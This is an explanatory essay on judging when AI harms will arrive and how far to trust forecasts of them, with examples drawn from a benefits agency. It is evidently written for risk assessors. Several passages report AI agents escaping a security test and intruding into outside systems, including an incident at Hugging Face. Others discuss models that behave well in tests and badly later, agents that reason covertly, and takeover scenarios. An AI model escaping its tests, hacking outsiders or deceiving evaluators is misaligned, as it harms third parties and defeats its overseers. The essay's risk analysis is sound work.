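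Lazar thinks looking ahead is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold: progress is rapid, discoveries could reach wide use quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. The second condition is contested, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow. Lazar replies that companies can send a new model to billions of people in a software update. He notes that by 2010, research on predicting clicks could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. For the agency, the speed of adoption probably depends on who is adopting, because fraudsters and claimants will start using new agents before the agency finishes its procurement.

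Lazar cites biased algorithms as evidence that foresight works. He says they have done less damage than the research literature gave reason to fear, because researchers exposed the problem early, developed remedies and argued against the worst uses. That is plausible, but he gives no estimate of what would have happened without the warnings. By contrast, the Trust & Technology Initiative says widespread concern followed publicised failures such as racial bias in parole scores. Lazar's examples of failed foresight are more convincing. Several writers reasoned from the technology, paid too little attention to the people using it, and so predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in filter bubbles or that synthetic content would destroy democracy on its own.

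### Is transformative AI inside the horizon?

Lazar thinks it is, and gives three main reasons. If transformative AI arrives within a decade, which he considers a real possibility, it will probably resemble current systems in design, at least as much as DeepSeek's R1 resembles OpenAI's much older GPT-2. Society will probably still look much as it does today. And the companies now at the frontier will probably build it, so people can already influence its development. Anyone who expects a different kind of AI, or a very different world by the time it arrives, should reject his conclusion.

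The argument from design is weaker than it looks. Few people who studied GPT-2 could have predicted what R1 would do. Lazar says it was once plausible to argue that language models had a ceiling, because they used the same amount of computation for every token (a word or part of one) and could not easily abandon a bad line of reasoning. Developers then eased both limits by training models to reason at length before answering.

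His point about society also has a limit, because transformative AI would change society rapidly. Today's institutions are a good guide to the world it would enter, but a poor guide to the world a few years later. An assessor can reasonably ask how such a system would first affect the courts, the labour market or the benefits agency, but should put much less trust in a description of the society that eventually emerges. Lazar similarly prefers tracing how AI would drive change to imagining life ten years after its arrival.

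### Nordmann's critique of speculative ethics

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, would not go nearly this far. Writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he objected to a habit of argument he called "if and then". The speaker begins with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. In one of his examples, paralysed patients using a brain implant could spell out 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. The draft minutes of a workshop projected this trend to something like natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that picking out letters by concentrating was not the start of a trend towards transmitting thoughts.

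Nordmann found the same habit in writing about AI. Bostrom had argued that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating a lack of proof that something was impossible as a reason to take it seriously. He preferred the way people had approached global warming. They first made sure the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He also thought ethical concern was too scarce to devote to implausible futures, although that objection depends on whether such work takes attention from present problems.

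Defenders of speculation reply that if ethicists kept to current or likely issues, they would leave scientists without guidance on where their research should lead and would have to give up some of the most important projects in ethics. A terrible enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. People's sense of what is likely also depends partly on what they want to happen, so dismissing a scenario as too incredible to discuss is not a neutral judgment. On this view, ethicists should worry less about how speculative a scenario is and more about how much is at stake.

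This reply is right that a low probability doesn't make a harm negligible, but an assessor still needs a way to limit her list, because anyone can invent another catastrophe with a tiny, unknown probability. Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he doesn't count it as applied ethics. The agency could apply this by recording beside each harm whether the evidence is an audit, a test of an existing model or a thought experiment.

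Nordmann also says people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking, for example, whether it underwrites research that someone is currently funding. Companies are funding work whose stated aim is superintelligence, so his test now gives ethicists a reason to examine that aim, whether or not they believe the companies will succeed.

In one of his examples, Nordmann mocked the idea that growing machine agency would force societies to rewrite their criminal codes and hold machines responsible. Within twenty years, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, want companies to be liable for what their agents do. The growth in machine agency was real, but the legal response looks different from what people had imagined. Lazar's method handles cases like this well because it lets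 analysts identify a hazard without committing themselves to everything that might follow.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

An assessor also needs to know how a harm would build up, as well as when it would arrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system that grows more powerful as it reaches every part of society. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until an event that society could once have survived causes collapse.

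Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

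Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, since economies recovered. The scenario describes how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and monitoring to develop the hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, share the concern with gradual damage but doubt that it would be existential. They also focus less on attackers and more on ordinary companies and governments using AI for their own ends.

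The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small shocks didn't cause the failures that might have led to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell below a tipping point. A long period without accidents can therefore mean that a system is using up its margin of safety. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have run stress tests, which estimate how a sudden shock would affect a bank.

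The agency could run one on itself. Suppose it once had 80 caseworkers who could each decide 50 claims a week by hand, or 4,000 in total, slightly more than the 3,850 or so that arrive. If the agency cuts five posts a year because the software is doing well, no single cut seems to matter. After eight years, the records of normal operation would show nothing wrong, but the remaining 40 caseworkers could decide only 2,000 claims a week, so every week without the software would leave about 1,850 people waiting.

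The distinction also affects who should monitor the risks. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised international oversight of the most advanced AI, and for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data. A benefits agency can contribute little to overseeing superintelligence, but it could well be among the first to notice that all the claims systems in a region depend on one vendor.

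### Risks whose true level may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if people are uncertain whether its true level is zero and further research could, at least in principle, settle the question. By this definition, the asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. This is the risk that advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intent.

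Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that an AI that took instructions too literally would fail long before any organisation gave it much power. They are responding to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down. They accept that a model might behave well in tests and badly later, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help to detect it.

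A speculative risk can still deserve a high priority. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent confident that a certain disaster is impossible, but thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of happening if she is wrong. Her overall estimate is 20 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1 per cent, which would be alarming if the disaster were large enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts much faster change, rightly objects to treating speculative risks as a separate, low-priority category. The label identifies risks that research might rule out, which is a good reason to fund the research, but it is no guide to how much to prepare in the meantime.

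Events since 2025 have made the label harder to apply to AI as a whole. AI agents have gotten out of a test and intruded into outside systems, so nobody can now say that the risk of this may be zero. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their original essay paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they think the incidents support their expectation that warning signs appear gradually, since the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

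The label still fits catastrophic loss of control, because incidents of limited harm do not show that a catastrophe is possible. But they weaken one reason for expecting the true level to be zero. The paperclip reply depends on developers discovering bad behaviour in settings where it can do little damage, and these agents affected outsiders while their developers were still testing them. Many AI safety researchers also expect agents to get better at reasoning covertly. If they are right, the clumsiness of the agents caught so far is poor evidence that later ones will be clumsy too.

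### Five harms on the four scales

The table applies the four dimensions to five harms and shows how each harm would build up. The entries are judgements, and some will need to change as evidence comes in.

| Harm | AI required | Timing and duration of effects | Certainty | Extremity | How it builds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased benefit decisions | Today's | Now; debts and evictions can last for years | High, since auditors can check | Severe for some households | Accumulates |
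| AI agents intruding into outside systems | Today's | Now; brief if defenders respond quickly | High that it happens, low on how bad it could get | Limited so far, very large if it reached power grids | Suddenly, or through many small breaches |
| Job loss | Today's for some tasks, more advanced for whole occupations | Probably over years or decades | Low on scale and speed | Moderate to very large | Mostly accumulates |
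| Concentration of power | Today's, with more capable agents adding to it | Gradual and hard to reverse | Moderate on direction, low on size | Very large | Accumulates |
| Loss of human control | More capable than today's, by most accounts | Unknown, possibly permanent | Low; the catastrophic form may be impossible | Extreme | Suddenly, or as people hand over decisions |

None of the five harms is near-term on every scale. Biased decisions come closest, but the harm to a household can outlast the software that caused it. Most of the dispute over the technological horizon concerns the last row, although people can already study how officials come to rely on software they cannot question.

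"Job loss" is too broad for one row. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects future jobs to be radically different but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He accepts that a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, could make his framework unreliable. An agency losing twenty clerks to automation and a society in which most people's work has lost its value would differ on all four scales. An assessor should list these harms separately, or she may use the good evidence about clerks to support a claim about the whole economy.

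### Common sorting errors

People often treat slow harms as small. Power becomes concentrated without any single event that an incident register would record, and the agency's yearly staff cuts would each look harmless until the outage. One remedy is to record the total change over several years as well as the change since the last review.

Assessors can also easily mistake an unfamiliar harm for a distant one. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran exercises in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response in the exercises lagged well behind what the models could do. A little over a year later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found an autonomous agent inside its systems. Scientific American's *OpenAI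 admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported that the agent came from an OpenAI security test. An assessor who sorted harms by precedent in 2025 would have placed such an incident far in the future.

Familiar words can make change sound more predictable than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Even if AI spreads gradually, as they expect, people still have to allow for very large changes, including some that nobody foresees.

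Judging each decision alone is the hardest error to notice. Vredenburgh shows how it defeats the precautionary principle, roughly the principle that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose each new AI model has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A regulator might reasonably approve any one of them for its benefits. Over 100 models, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, which she might have rejected if asked about the whole series. The principle does not specify whether to assess one model or a hundred, so someone has to choose the scope.

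## Estimating likelihood and timing, and how far to trust the estimates

Vredenburgh could suppose that each new model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, but an assessor needs evidence for her estimates. She can count cases of present harm, while for later harms she has to rely on expert opinion, people's bets, and extrapolations of trends in computing power and test scores.

### Incident records and audits

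An incident register counts only the harms that someone noticed and reported. If only a third of the agency's 6,000 wrongly refused claimants appealed and won, the register would show 2,000 errors. If it showed 3,000 the next year, the software might have got worse, or a charity might have started helping people to appeal.

The agency can estimate the missing cases by comparing two lists. Suppose the charity knows of 300 wrongly refused claimants, and 150 of them are also among the 2,000 who appealed successfully. If half of all wrongly refused claimants also appealed successfully, there would be 4,000 in total. That is closer to the truth than 2,000 but still too low, because people who go to a charity are more likely than others to appeal.

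Under-reporting doesn't affect an audit, since the auditors choose which claims to check. Audits are less reliable for rare harms. If the auditors check 1,000 claims and find no payment to the wrong person, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 600 claims a year. Audits also depend on the auditors' decisions being correct. If two caseworkers disagree about 2 per cent of the claims they both decide, part of the software's measured 3 per cent error rate may come from human error.

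### Surveys of AI researchers

For later harms, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the main forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.

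Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed the largest survey. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or journals and answered in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Their combined forecast gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It gave the full automation of labour a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

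The 69-year gap is odd. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the time employers would need to adopt the technology, but respondents estimated when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. A machine that outperforms humans at every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. People apparently picture something different when they read "occupation" instead of "task". An assessor who quotes 2047 or 2116 without the question therefore leaves out much of what produced the answer.

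The 2047 estimate is also a calculated figure that no respondent necessarily gave. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement calls. The survey a year earlier had produced a median of 2060, so the median shifted by 13 years between the two surveys.

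Forecasts can also be misreported. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly, asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. LEAP first presented the average answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of that scenario, and corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

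### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

On sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, people forecast events and gain points or money for being right. Combining many forecasts cancels out some individual errors, and the forecasts change with the news faster than annual surveys do. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But people must be able to judge whether the event has happened, so the sites use narrow definitions that are easier to meet, which probably makes their dates earlier than the surveys'.

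Financial incentives also work poorly for forecasts about distant events. Suppose the market price implies a 50 per cent chance of an event within twenty years, and a trader is sure the true chance is 60 per cent. If she buys, her expected gain is 20 per cent over twenty years, which is less than 1 per cent a year. She would earn more from a savings account, so the price may stay wrong. Because few people trade on distant questions, a wealthy investor in AI companies could also move the price cheaply.

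### Models based on computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, based such a model on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs and arrived at a median date of about 2050. The method's main advantage is that it makes every assumption visible, but estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of thousands or more.

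How much this matters depends on how fast computing power grows. The computing power behind leading models has increased at least fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 1,000-fold error moves the date by about five years. If growth slowed to 40 per cent a year, the same error would move it by about twenty years.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Even 2043 "now feels on the late side", according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. When another analyst put more recent data into the model, the central estimate was around 2030. The model's structure may have been reasonable all along, but anyone who relied on the original inputs would have planned around a much later date.

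### Extending trends

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times human professionals on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months, and for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 it was nearly five hours. Three more doublings would bring it to about 40 hours, a working week. That would take 21 months if the horizon kept doubling every seven months, or a year if it doubled every four.

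The arithmetic is easy, but the result is harder to interpret. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes huge weaknesses in using time horizons to predict when AI will replace a company's programmers. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, and forecasters disagree about how much the trend will accelerate. An agent that fails half the time would also be useless to the benefits agency for deciding appeals, though it might suit a fraudster who can send in a hundred claims.

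Test scores are also hard to trust because developers may train models for the test. GPT-4 could guess missing answer options in one widely used exam 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions before. Narayanan and Kapoor object to exam scores even when models have not been trained for the test. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but argue that this shows very little about whether it can practise law.

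### RAND's strong and weak signals

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people use to judge where AI is heading.

| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more capable AI |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters may be biased |
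| Performance rising predictably with computing power and data | Medium | The pattern may break under new methods |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it has predicted anything, so a signal can be rated "high" without a good forecasting record. The rating for investment looks too high because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the companies spending the most often make the boldest predictions and may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind a rival. An assessor can reasonably conclude from the table that developers are putting far more resources into AI and that informed opinion had shifted toward earlier dates over the previous five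 years, but she can't use it to estimate a specific year.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Most of the newest forecasts give much earlier dates than the 2023 survey. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

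Other people have revised their dates too. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz notes that there are also many sceptics. These forecasts are about different events, so they do not simply confirm one another.

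Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

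Both inputs are uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the investigation, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. With an estimate of 1.1 and the same 80 per cent, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8 per cent. METR also removed from the public version the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause.

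Lifland and colleagues used several methods and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Some of these methods start from the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be. One method uses employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

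Even so, an assessor should not dismiss these forecasts. METR spent eleven weeks with a company's internal data and staff, far better access than outside forecasters usually have, and the 2023 respondents had none of this evidence. The assessor can reasonably treat very capable AI within two years as a serious possibility.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Two of these forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have published enough estimates to show how much a careful forecaster's estimate can change. The table gives the year by which each thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

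| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, both men moved their dates later, Lifland by more than three years. By April they had moved them partway back, and in November they and their co-authors put the chance of AI of this kind arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

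Some newspapers made the earlier delay look bigger than it was by comparing the old mode with the new median. *AI 2027* described its authors' mode, the year they thought most likely. A forecaster's median is the date by which she gives the event a 50 per cent chance of happening. If she gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every later year somewhat less, her mode is 2027, but her median may be several years later.

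The forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds in public. But in August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration they inferred three months later. Either something quite unlikely happened or the model understated the uncertainty. An agency that had fixed a five-year budget around any one of these dates would have needed a new budget within the year.

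### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasts can go out of date in weeks. In April and May 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by December. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, while "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, said 3.5 hours and the public said 3. According to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI had already reached 3 hours in April.

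Forecasts about a year ahead have a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts with results and finds one large miss. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not looked at the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. People who expected AGI soon were about as accurate as people who expected it much later, so one year's results can't show which group's forecasts for the 2030s are more reliable.

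Todd found that over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI researchers underestimated it less. He had himself predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. But most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Predicting social effects may be quite a separate skill from predicting test scores, and it is the one the benefits agency needs more.

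Forecasters and AI researchers have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's later scoring. It did so in July 2025. The AI researchers in a December 2024 survey thought that AI would solve a problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. According to Todd, it seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

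Some forecasts have placed AI progress too early, so bringing every date forward would not correct them all. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scores an older survey of AI researchers, who had placed six milestones too early and six too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent.

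For longer periods, the best evidence comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. In 2023, he and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Tetlock's team had chosen subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

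Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2015) compared 95 predictions of when AGI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Predictors tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. Many of the 95 were casual remarks about vague targets, so the result is weak evidence against a careful modern forecast, but it does mean that nobody has a record of being right about this. The scores suggest that AI test results can be predicted about a year ahead, and sometimes less, while nobody has shown that the date of AGI can be predicted at any range.

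### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about AI can affect the outcome because AI companies respond to them, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what astronomers say about it. A prediction that AGI is near can attract money and talent, which bring it nearer. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The industry turned it into a shared schedule, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast can also be self-defeating. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates together with a call to pause AI development. If people believed the dates and governments agreed to a pause as a result, the dates would turn out wrong.

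If the agency's staff predict 5,000 forged claims next year, tighten their checks and then see only 500, an auditor might likewise conclude that they had exaggerated. They can avoid this by stating that the forecast assumes the checks stay as they are.

### Whether an AI catastrophe has a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting numbers on the likelihood of AI catastrophe. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound probability needs either a reference class, which is a large set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate, or an exact model of the process. Car insurers have the first, and poker players have the second because they know what is in the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so an estimate of "10 per cent" is a personal judgement.

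Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting them. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, and the two groups still disagreed after months of structured argument.

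The usual reply, from decision theory, is that anyone who has to act reveals a probability, whether or not she states one. Suppose the agency could spend £100,000 preparing for a wave of forged claims that would cost £4 million, and that preparation would prevent half the loss. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of the wave is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of £2 million is £100,000. A director who refuses to spend it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if she calls the probability unknowable.

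This reply is right that doing nothing is also a decision, but it gives no reason to believe a particular number. The break-even chance of 5 per cent depends on the other guesses, and it rises to 25 per cent if preparation would prevent only a tenth of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI policy, saying that nobody can be sure whether some measures would reduce the risk or increase it. Some decision rules need no probabilities, so a director who uses one has not implicitly assumed any.

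An assessor can still use the break-even figure, the probability above which a measure would be worthwhile. She only has to judge whether the chance of a catastrophe is plausibly above that figure, rather than estimate it exactly. The experts and the superforecasters would give the same answer if the figure were 0.01 per cent, but different answers if it were 1 per cent. In the second case, averaging their estimates would only hide the disagreement.

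### Recording an estimate

An estimate is much more useful if someone can later check whether it was right. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term precisely enough to test, sets out what would have to happen along the way, and puts the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6 per cent. It also credits Anthropic for making a prediction, which many companies avoid doing.

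The agency could record its own estimates in the same spirit. The figures for forged evidence here are invented.

| | Wrong refusals | Forged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Valid claims that the software refuses, as judged by two caseworkers | AI that can produce payslips without human help, at least half of which pass the agency's checks |
| Range | 4,000 to 8,000 a year | 20 to 70 per cent chance by the end of 2027 |
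| Basis | Audit of 1,000 random claims | Tests on the latest models, and the judgement of three staff |
| Assumptions | Same software, rules and mix of claimants | Same checks, and no deliberate slowdown in AI development |
| What would change it | A new version of the software, or a jump in successful appeals | A new model whose forgeries pass one check in ten |

The staff should write down their ranges separately before they discuss them, or everyone will probably adopt the most senior person's number. If one person says 5 to 10 per cent and another says 60 to 80, the agency should record both ranges and the reasons for them. It should also keep old estimates after someone revises them, so that in two years it will know whose forecasts to trust and how far ahead to trust them.

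## Checking whether work on present and later harms competes

Before the agency's director weighs wrong refusals against forged claims, she should find out whether she has to choose between them. She has to divide her staff's time, but a searchable log of every automated decision would help with both problems. An auditor could search it for wrong refusals and a colleague for sudden bursts of machine-written claims.

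People who say that one concern in AI policy crowds out another may mean that the two compete for public attention, for research money and staff, or for legislators' time for AI. They may also mean that a rule that reduces one danger can increase another, which can happen even when attention, money and time are plentiful. Each of these four claims needs separate evidence, since voters could worry about both concerns while the two still compete for a foundation's budget.

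### The distraction claim

The distraction claim is that talk of AI catastrophe takes one of these resources away from people dealing with present harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the Washington Post published a similarly dismissive piece a week later. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the think tank CEPS, directs the claim at legislators, complaining that longtermists, who prioritize the far future, would rather discuss hypothetical extinction than regulate the AI that hospitals and public administrations already use.

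*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch, makes a broader claim of competition that covers attention, money and access to politicians. It accepts that long-term risks matter, but objects to how much the idea of superintelligence dominates the debate. It cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and the funder's fellowship programme, which placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. These facts are good evidence of influence, but they don't show what Heinrich or Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done about present harms.

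*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda and colleagues, 2025) separates the causal steps in this argument. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction. They concede that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

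### What catastrophe headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on AI catastrophe, all on immediate harms, or all on benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

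Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

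| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

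Six of the seven estimates go the opposite way from the distraction claim, although only one of those six is statistically significant. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, just misses the usual cut-off for significance. The third experiment did not replicate that drop, and its results imply a true change between about −0.2 and +0.4. A general effect as large as −0.42 is therefore unlikely, but the third experiment included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect among them.

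The experiments are much weaker evidence about scarcity. A participant can give both bias and extinction a nine, but an editor has to choose which one goes on the front page. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage. The participants were members of the public recruited through a survey site, and they had no budgets or hearings to allocate. A senator could remain as worried about discrimination as before and still give the only free hearing to biological weapons. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), rightly says that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from the same experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

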